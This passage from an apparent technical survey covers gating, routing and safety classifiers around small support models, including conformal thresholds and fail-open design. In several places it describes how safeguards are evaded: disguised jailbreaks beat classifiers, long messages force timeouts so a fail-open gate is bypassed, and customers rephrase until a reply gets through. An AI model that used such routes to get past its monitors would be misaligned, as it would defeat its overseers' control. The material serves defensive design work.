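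For single attributes, gates averaged 84.1 and written instructions 80.3, but the gates' lead depends on four harmful behaviours among the 14: complying with dangerous requests, toxicity, bias and deception. Models often refuse written requests for these. Without these four behaviours, instructions lead by 89.1 to 86.5. Gates also made it harder to get an informal style, which scored 15.4 with a gate and 48.1 with a constant strength.

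Joint gates did better than instructions on some harmless pairs. When Llama 3.1 8B had to combine a language with step-by-step reasoning, the gates scored 79.9 and instructions scored 69.6.

Steering also lowered scores on general knowledge. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 67.0% on four multiple-choice tests without steering, 62.2% with two joint gates, 55.8% with three joint gates and 51.2% with two constant vectors.

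After joint training, the gates in Llama 3.1 8B were strongly active together much more often than before, and more often with opposite signs. The directions were nearly perpendicular, as were the updates that Choudhary and colleagues merged. In both studies, a low cosine between two changes did not mean that the behaviours would combine well.

*SYNC* (Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues, 2026) avoids training a gate by choosing where to add each vector. For each new token, it measures how closely recent activations in each layer align with each vector, then adds each vector in a layer where the model currently seems most receptive to it. In two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, this gave the strongest steering in 21 of 28 comparisons with averaged vectors and vectors in fixed layers. But it failed badly with one set of vectors for Mistral 7B, where its effect on flattery was slightly negative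 while fixed layers worked well.

### Judging a condition and choosing an action

A gate could also use the model's internal result of evaluating a rule. System prompts often contain rules of the form "if P, do A, otherwise B", such as "If the customer asks for legal advice, decline; otherwise answer." *Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, 2026) looks for separate steps inside models that follow such rules. Its main example is the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", followed by eight worked examples and a new number.

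They used activation patching, which copies one layer's activations from one run of the model into another. The receiving prompt had a number above 5, so the model's normal answer was "dog". The source prompts changed the number, the rule or both. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers.

| Source prompt | Number above 5? | Source's own answer | Answer after copying at layers 20–22 | Answer after copying at layer 23 |
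|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule | no | cat | cat | cat |
| Dog and cat swapped | yes | cat | dog | cat |
| Dog and cat swapped | no | dog | cat | dog |

The last two rows distinguish the judgement about the condition from the answer. Activations copied at layers 20–22 encode whether the condition is true, and the receiving prompt's rule then determines the word. Activations copied one layer later encode the word itself.

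Thavarasa and Sukumar found the judgement in 17 of 18 combinations of three models and six languages, including Tamil and Sinhala. The other combination fell just short of their cut-off at the layer their procedure selected, but passed at another layer. In Gemma 3 4B, they also found the judgement with other conditions, such as whether a letter is a vowel, and with the answers "block" and "allow".

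The step that selects the action was much less general. A direction trained to swap "dog" and "cat" did so on every test item, but it swapped "fox" and "owl" at most 1.3% of the time. Training on two other word pairs together did not help with "fox" and "owl". The dog-and-cat direction still worked at least 97% of the time when the rule was in Tamil or Chinese and the answer words stayed in English, so it was tied to the words rather than to the language of the rule.

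This makes the judgement a better target for a gate. The provider could train a probe to detect, before the model writes anything, whether it classifies the condition as true, and use ordinary code to send the fixed refusal. A gate that pushed the model along a learned refusal direction might stop working if someone changed "decline" to "refuse" in the rule. Probing the judgement could also reveal cases where the model identifies a legal question but answers it anyway.

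The study doesn't show that such a probe would work everywhere. The judgement appeared at similar depths across languages, but Thavarasa and Sukumar did not train a probe in one language and test it in another. They also analysed only prompts that the model answered correctly. If the model misclassifies "Can I stop paying while my line is down?" as a non-legal question, the probe will probably repeat the error. Sadasivan's hidden-state gate failed on fresh questions, so a probe also needs testing on new inputs.

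### When the gate itself is wrong

All the trained gates described here depend on examples, as adapters do. Suppose the gate in the earlier two-adapter case picks the wrong adapter for 10% of billing questions. The gated model still replies briefly to about 80% of all billing questions, compared with 50% for the merged model. But it has only a 12% chance of replying briefly to a misrouted question, so those customers would have been better off with the merged model.

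A gate can also select an adapter for a question unlike either training set. If a message about contract law happens to give $x_2 = 0.1$, a gate that checks only the sign will load the billing adapter. The proportions in a softmax gate like the one in TrinityX always add up to 1, so the gate has to use some module even if none is suitable. A developer can add an option that leaves the original model unchanged, but the gate must learn when to choose it. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) found that selecting a single adapter for each input could seriously limit performance, then tested merging several likely ones.

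Gurgurov and colleagues tested their joint gates on questions in seven languages that the gates had not been trained on, including Hindi and Greek. The gates scored 0.68, compared with 0.45 for constant vectors and 0.79 for written instructions. The unfamiliar languages may only partly explain why the gates scored lower than instructions, because the test also left out the safety behaviours, on which instructions often do worst.

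New combinations are harder still. Gurgurov and colleagues trained a new set of joint gates for each pair, so the 82.5 comes from pairs used in training. Only the gates trained individually, which scored 64.8, were tested in combinations they had not been trained on. Training gates for another combination takes only minutes, but developers must also test them. According to *LoRAWeaver* (2026), many trained routers handle only a predefined set of adapters, so developers must also retrain or update them when the set grows.

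If the provider keeps its safety adapter active on every input and lets the gate choose only among the others, a routing mistake can't switch the safety adapter off. The provider still has to test that adapter alongside each of the others, since a larger update might overwhelm it, as the refusal training did to the harm grades.

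## Routers and safety classifiers around a small model

A gate between adapters needs access to the model's weights, but developers can also surround a model with components that handle only its input and output. They can then replace a component without changing the model. The internet provider could put a router in front of the model, a safety classifier on its input or output, and an escalation rule after it that passes difficult or suspicious cases to a larger model or a member of staff. These components are usually trained models with their own error rates, unlike a rule-based checker that counts words.

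### How the errors combine

The earlier estimate that 0.2% of replies would contain undetected legal advice assumed that the support model gives legal advice in 2% of its replies and that the classifier misses 10% of those. But the model's own violations may be harder to detect than the test examples behind the 10% figure. A model trained to avoid legal advice will seldom write "you should sue" and is more likely to write "you can hold back this month's payment until the line works", which looks like ordinary customer service. A classifier trained on similar data may miss the same kind of sentence. If it misses 60% of this model's violations, 1.2% of replies will contain undetected legal advice, and testing the model and the classifier separately would not reveal the increase.

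Adding a second classifier helps only if it catches violations that the first one misses. If each classifier misses 10% of violations, the two together miss 1% when their errors are independent, but still 10% when they miss the same ones.

False alarms matter too, because good replies greatly outnumber bad ones. Let $\pi$ be the share of bad replies, $m$ the gate's miss rate and $f$ the share of good replies it blocks. The share of blocked replies that were really bad, called the precision, is

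$$\frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)f}$$

With $\pi = 2\%$, $m = 10\%$ and $f = 3\%$, the gate correctly blocks 1.8% of all replies and wrongly blocks 2.94%, so only about 38% of blocked replies are bad. If the gate misses 60% of failures, that share falls to 21%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% at the original miss rate would raise the share to 79%.

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) presents a 0.6-billion-parameter safety classifier for Russian and English. It reports a case in which 6.5% of 945 responses were harmful, and 15 more false alarms and one more miss were enough to lower precision from 68.9% to 56.8%.

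### Small models as routers

Johnson and Lee (2026), in *Evaluating Small Language Models for Front-Door Routing*, tested whether models with 1 to 4 billion parameters can classify prompts for routing to other models. Each prompt belonged to one of six categories: simple code, complex code, simple reasoning, complex reasoning, autonomous work with several outputs, and creative writing combined with structured output. A lookup table would then match each category to a model. Johnson and Lee required 85% accuracy and a decision within two seconds for 95% of requests. They ran two tests, both of which included Qwen2.5-3B.

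| Model | Test | Correct category (%) | Median delay (s) | 95% of decisions within (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 40.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1 | 71.7 | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1 | 78.3 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 2 | 51.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2 | 79.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2 | 83.0 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

No model met both the accuracy and speed requirements. Qwen2.5-3B was fast enough but fell 6 to 7 points short on accuracy (6 to 8 in the abstract), and the other small models fell much further short. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and ran on its maker's servers, was two points short on accuracy and too slow.

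Both tests used the same 60 prompts. The second sent each model 400 requests by repeating these prompts, but greedy decoding gives the same answer each time. Qwen2.5-3B's 47 correct answers out of 60 are compatible with a true accuracy from about 66% to 87%. The benchmark therefore can't rule out that this model meets the requirement, or show that DeepSeek-V3 is really more accurate.

The averages also hide large differences between categories. Qwen2.5-1.5B labelled all ten autonomous tasks correctly, but none of the 20 reasoning tasks. Some of Phi-4-mini's errors were formatting failures that made 8.5% of its outputs unreadable to software. A token mask would have prevented those, but the model was right on only 56.6% of the readable outputs.

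Johnson and Lee recommend using Qwen2.5-3B first and passing hard cases to DeepSeek-V3. A router can't identify those cases from Qwen2.5-3B's stated confidence, which was 1.0 on all 60 prompts, including the 13 the model got wrong.

A router that misses the 85% mark could still save money. Suppose the provider's small model costs 1 unit per answer, a large model costs 10, and half of the questions are easy enough for the small one. Sending everything to the large model costs 10 units per question, and a perfect router would reduce this to 5.5. A router that is right about 80% of the easy questions and 80% of the hard ones costs 6.5, if the large model redoes every answer that the small one gets wrong. But this assumes that the wrong answers are noticed. Otherwise, one question in ten is answered by a model that can't handle it. Johnson and Lee did not run the models behind the router, so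 their study doesn't show whether correct labels lead to better or cheaper answers.

The small router is also not necessarily cheaper. Johnson and Lee count its cost per request as zero because no outside company charges for it, but the graphics card it runs on rents for about $0.75 an hour, or $18 a day. DeepSeek-V3 cost $0.034 for 400 decisions, or $8.50 per 100,000. At 100,000 requests a day, the small router costs about twice as much as DeepSeek-V3 unless the card is also used for other work.

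Johnson and Lee also left out an obvious alternative, a much smaller classifier fine-tuned on labelled requests. They expect one trained on as few as 200 examples to classify requests with high accuracy in under a tenth of a second, and they plan to test this. A provider with stable categories and an archive of conversations already sorted into them should probably try that first. A general language model is more attractive when the categories change often, because a developer can update them by editing the prompt.

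### Routing where decisions need an explanation

In regulated fields such as finance and medicine, a company may also have to explain how its system reached a decision. *Small Language Model Enhancement Strategies in Practice* (Oh and Yeom, 2026), an extended abstract from an AAAI symposium, compares fine-tuning, cascading and prompt augmentation on this point. In a cascade, a small model passes an input to a larger one when its confidence is low.

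The methods differ in what they add to the small model's input at runtime. Fine-tuning adds nothing because it changes the weights instead, which can reduce the model's general ability. Cascading also adds nothing, because it sends hard inputs to a different model and discards the small model's probabilities. Prompt augmentation adds text that an auditor could later read, such as retrieved documents, written guidance or formal rules. Oh and Yeom argue that cascades make bias harder to trace because they spread the reasons for a decision over several models.

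This is a taxonomy with open questions rather than an experiment, so it doesn't show which method is most accurate or easiest to audit. One open question, which the provider could easily test, is how well a small model would use the router's probabilities. A router that gives a message a 55% chance of being about billing and a 40% chance of being about a fault normally reports only "billing". The software could instead give both numbers to the small model, which might then ask the customer which problem to deal with.

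### A 3-billion-parameter safety classifier

Many safety classifiers have a fixed list of harms built into their weights. In August 2026, Mistral AI released a classifier that instead takes its rule from the prompt. According to Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, each request contains an instruction about context and strictness, one yes-or-no question, and the text or image to judge. For example, the provider could ask, "Does this reply give legal advice?"

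The software applies the softmax to the model's scores for just two tokens, "yes" and "no". If "yes" scores 2 higher than "no", its probability is 0.88. At the default threshold of 0.5, the gate blocks the text whenever "yes" scores higher than "no".

The technical report *Shieldstral* (2026) describes 54.1 million training examples. Many pair one text with several questions, so that the right answer depends on the rule. For example, a text that encourages arson gets "yes" for a question about physical violence and "no" for one about a similar category. In a test on unfamiliar categories, a version trained only on public data caught 46.0% of violations. Adding examples written by a language model to separate similar categories raised this to 95.0%, but precision fell from 90.8% to 75.9%. Merging those two versions with a general instruction-following model produced a model that caught 85.7%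 of violations with 92.0% precision. This merge probably worked better than the merge of harm grading and refusal in Gemma because both safety versions had learned the same task.

Mistral AI reports that Shieldstral has an average F1 score of 84.9% on text benchmarks, equal to that of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which is almost seven times as large. On the final test of unfamiliar categories, Shieldstral scored 91.3% and the larger model 94.1%. The larger model is much slower because it writes out its reasoning before each verdict.

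The unfamiliar categories were new mostly in their names and boundaries, since ten of the twelve broad groups, including physical harm and privacy, had counterparts in training. Legal advice from an internet provider is in neither list, so the 91.3% is weak evidence of how well Shieldstral would enforce that rule.

An F1 score also depends on how common violations are in the test. Suppose a classifier catches 85% of violations and wrongly flags 15% of good texts. If half of the test texts are violations, its F1 score is 85%. If only 2% of the provider's replies are violations, the same classifier has a precision of about 10% and an F1 score of about 18%.

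Shieldstral's results varied by language, mainly on prompts. Its F1 score on prompts was 91.4% in English, 85.6% in French, 77.9% in Arabic and 55.5% in Indonesian. On responses, it scored 88.4% in English and 94.1% in Indonesian. Its model card, Mistral AI's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, lists Arabic and German among the supported languages but not Indonesian. The technical report's language table has no separate row for German, so the provider would have to measure performance in German itself. According to the card, the classifier can also be less reliable on encoded text, transliterated text and very long documents.

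### Tests by other developers

*Iris Content Guard* (2026), a paper by the developers of a competing classifier, tested Shieldstral against their own. It replaced each classifier's default threshold with the lowest one that flagged no more than 5% of safe texts. Shieldstral then caught 40.4% of harmful requests and 65.7% of harmful responses, while the competing classifier caught 78.6% and 93.2%. Raising the limit to 10% increased Shieldstral's figures to 55.3% and 76.3%.

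The developers had an interest in the outcome, and a different test set might change the gap. But the method is closer than an F1 score to what a provider needs. If the 5% setting carried over to the provider's replies, about 0.7% of all replies would break the rule and get through, and only 21% of blocked replies would break it.

Research on other classifiers also supports testing each language separately. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, found that every family of classifiers scored highest in English. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) has 21,640 human-verified samples covering eight Southeast Asian languages, and classifiers did worse on it than on English texts.

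However, translation doesn't always make a classifier worse. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) tested classifiers that judge the actions of AI agents. One, ShieldAgent, changed 12.1% of its verdicts when the cases were in Swahili, compared with 1.6% in a placebo condition. It blocked 44% of harmless steps in English and 5.3 percentage points fewer in Swahili, while catching as many unsafe ones. Another, Safiron, caught 2.8 points fewer unsafe cases in Swahili. A provider that sets one threshold on English messages could therefore get more false alarms in one language and more misses in another.

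A rule written into the prompt may not work as intended either. *SingGuard* (2026) warns that a classifier may not adapt its judgement to a new policy in the prompt. Its developers therefore trained their classifier on the same text under different rules, relabelling the text for each version of the rules. Pakzad (2026), in *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, describes tests at Mozilla.ai with rules for answering refugees' questions. Classifiers gave different scores when the same rules were written in English and in Farsi. They also often approved claims they had no way to check, such as that an aid organisation exists.

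Giving the classifier a search tool can help with such claims, but only if it uses the tool. In a session with 35 participants, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 4.1 tool calls per judgement, while GPT-5 Nano averaged 0.2. Verdicts with and without tools agreed 90% of the time. In one case, a search exposed a factual error that the version without tools had missed.

Safety classifiers are also weak against unfamiliar attacks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), all the classifiers did worse on newly written prompts than on public benchmarks, some much worse. The new prompts were also harder, because they hid harmful requests behind professional-sounding contexts, while the public ones were more openly harmful. The drop therefore reflects difficulty as well as unfamiliarity, but real attackers can also choose hard prompts.

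### A safety gate in the weights

A separate classifier takes memory and time, which may be scarce on a phone. In *EASE*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to do some of this work themselves. These models write out a safety analysis only when a request resembles an attack that would otherwise succeed.

Training has two phases. In the first, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model is given the relevant safety policy and writes analyses of 10,000 harmful requests, which the small model learns to reproduce without seeing the policy. Larger reasoning models made worse teachers, much as Li, Yue and colleagues had found for other tasks. After the first phase, the small model analyses nearly every request, even harmless ones.

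The second phase teaches the small model when to skip the analysis. Shi and colleagues tried 10,000 disguised harmful requests on the model from before the first phase and kept 1,500 that got past it. They trained the model to analyse these, and to respond directly to 1,750 general requests and 1,000 openly harmful ones.

The table compares EASE with two other kinds of safety training for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Refusal training uses only direct answers, and deliberative alignment trains the model to analyse every request. WildJailbreak and DAN are collections of disguised attacks, and HellaSwag is a harmless common-sense test.

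| Training | Successful attacks, WildJailbreak (%) | Successful attacks, DAN (%) | Tokens per answer, HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 42.79 | 8.41 | 29 |
| Refusal training | 23.26 | 6.10 | 30 |
| Deliberative alignment | 11.70 | 2.15 | 317 |
| EASE | 6.90 | 3.45 | 31 |

The model learned to analyse prompts selectively. It analysed 80% of the WildJailbreak attacks, 0.6% of openly harmful requests and none of the general test questions. Choosing the training attacks based on the model's own failures also mattered. With randomly chosen attacks, the success rate on WildJailbreak was 10.2%.

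The results on WildJailbreak probably overstate how well EASE works, because the 1,500 selected attacks came from the training part of the same collection. On DAN, deliberative alignment did better than EASE with this model, but EASE did better with the two 3-billion-parameter models. The harmless tests were multiple-choice and maths questions, which look nothing like attacks. Shi and colleagues did not test harmless questions that resemble attacks, which are the most likely to switch on a learned gate by mistake.

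The same classifier, Llama Guard 3 8B, filtered harmful answers out of the training data and counted successful attacks in the tests. If it can't detect a certain kind of harmful answer, examples could stay in the training data, and the model's own answers of that kind could count as safe in the results.

EASE needs no second model at runtime, but the provider can't replace the gate or adjust its threshold without more training. The gate is likely to fail on the same inputs as the model, since both rely on the same weights. A separate classifier trained on different data could still catch some attacks that the trained model misses.

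### A threshold with a bound on expected loss

A classifier that outputs a score needs a threshold. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2022, sets the threshold from labelled examples and bounds the expected loss. The bound holds even if the score is a poor predictor or isn't a correct probability.

The provider first defines a loss for each reply, for example 1 if the reply gives legal advice and the gate releases it, and 0 otherwise. The loss must have a maximum, $B$, and making the gate stricter must never increase it. The provider then labels $n$ replies and calculates their average loss $\hat R(t)$ for each threshold $t$, where the gate blocks every reply that scores $t$ or more. To keep the expected loss at or below a target $\alpha$, it chooses the highest threshold for which

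$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(t) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

By the theorem, the expected loss on the next reply is then at most $\alpha$, provided that this reply and the labelled ones are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Replies drawn independently from one unchanging source satisfy this condition.

Suppose the provider labels 999 replies, finds legal advice in 20, and wants at most 0.5% of all replies to be undetected violations. With $m$ undetected violations among the 999, the condition becomes

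$$\frac{m+1}{1000} \le 0.005$$

so the gate may miss four. If the five lowest scores among the 20 violations are 0.04, 0.11, 0.19, 0.32 and 0.47, the provider sets the threshold at 0.47. Any higher threshold would release a fifth violation.

This works because the new reply is equally likely to be any of the 1,000 replies formed by adding it to the labelled ones. If the provider knew the new reply's loss and chose the highest threshold with an average loss of at most 0.5% over all 1,000, the new reply's expected loss would also be at most 0.5%. The provider doesn't know that loss, so the formula uses the worst value, 1. This can only make the gate stricter, which never increases the loss.

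The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of labelled replies and over new replies, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too loose. With the numbers above, about one set in twenty would give a threshold that lets through more than 0.9% in the long run. The number of labels also limits how low the target can go. For a target of 0.1%, the provider needs at least 999 labelled replies, and the gate must catch every violation among them.

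The bound doesn't limit false alarms. A useless classifier can meet any target by blocking everything, so the provider should also check how many good replies score 0.47 or more.

Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail in use. Suppose the 999 replies come from last spring, and a new tariff then triples the share of replies with legal advice to 6%. If the gate still misses a fifth of them, 1.2% of replies are undetected violations, more than twice the bound. Replacing an adapter can have a similar effect by changing the kind of violation the model produces. Customers also break the assumption when they rephrase their questions until a reply gets through.

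The labels must also come from a random sample of all replies. If the provider labels only the replies that customers complained about, the bound applies only to those kinds of replies. Even with a random sample, the overall rate can hide a higher rate in one group. If 90% of conversations are in German, with 0.2% undetected violations, and 10% are in Turkish, with 3.2%, the overall rate is 0.5%. Setting a separate threshold for each language gives each its own bound, but it needs a separate set of labels for each language.

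### Escalating to a larger model or a person

A system that blocks a small model's reply can pass the question to a larger model. If the small model costs 1 unit per answer and the larger one costs 10, passing on 20% of questions brings the average cost to 3 units, compared with 10 for using the larger model every time. But the saving is worthwhile only if those 20% include most of the questions that the small model would get wrong.

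Sending cases to human reviewers is much more expensive. With 100,000 conversations a day and the first set of error rates above, the gate blocks 4,740 replies, of which 2,940 are fine. Reviewing them at two minutes each takes 158 hours a day, the work of about 20 full-time staff. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may also start approving cases without reading them carefully.

Ranking the cases helps when staff can't read them all. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation right after responding. Claude writes the type of harm, a one-sentence explanation and a priority score for human review. The assessment takes little extra computation, because the model has already processed the conversation and writes only a few more tokens.

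Self-assessment by Claude Fable 5, a large model, flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged and 94% of the high-priority ones, with 1% false positives. These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't show how many harmful conversations both missed. Zhang and colleagues found that self-assessment improves as models become more capable, which suggests that a 3-billion-parameter support model would do worse.

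### Delay, and what happens when the gate is down

A router delays every answer because no model can start until the router has chosen one. In Johnson and Lee's tests, the fastest routers took around a second. A classifier that checks the customer's message can run while the support model is writing, but one that checks the reply has to wait for the text. The provider must then either hold back the whole reply or show parts that it may later have to withdraw.

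Mistral AI recommends asking Shieldstral a separate question for each rule, so checking five rules takes five passes over the same text. For an overall verdict, a developer can instead list the categories in the instruction and ask one broad question. Shieldstral has as many parameters as the provider's support model, so keeping both loaded roughly doubles the memory needed.

A gate can also crash or take too long to respond. The system fails open if it then releases the reply unchecked, and fails closed if it holds the reply back. Suppose the classifier times out at random on 0.5% of replies. Failing open adds undetected violations in only about 0.01% of all replies, while failing closed leaves one customer in 200 without a normal answer. If the classifier stops completely for an hour, failing open releases about 4,200 unchecked replies, including around 80 violations.

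The better choice depends on the cost of each mistake. If a reply has probability $p$ of being bad, a released bad reply costs $H$ and a withheld good reply costs $C$, holding it back is cheaper when

$$p\,H > (1-p)\,C$$

If a share $p = 2\%$ of replies is bad, failing closed is better than failing open only when releasing a bad reply does more than 49 times as much harm as withholding a good one. Failing open might be reasonable for a rule about tone, but not for a tool call that cancels a contract.

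This calculation assumes that timeouts are unrelated to the reply's content. If a very long message can make the classifier time out, customers can bypass a gate that fails open by sending one. The provider could let the gate fail open after short timeouts on ordinary questions, and fail closed for messages above a set length. When the gate fails closed, the software can send a fixed sentence and put the customer in the queue for a member of staff. That works for a few timeouts, but an outage at a busy hour would put thousands of people in the queue.
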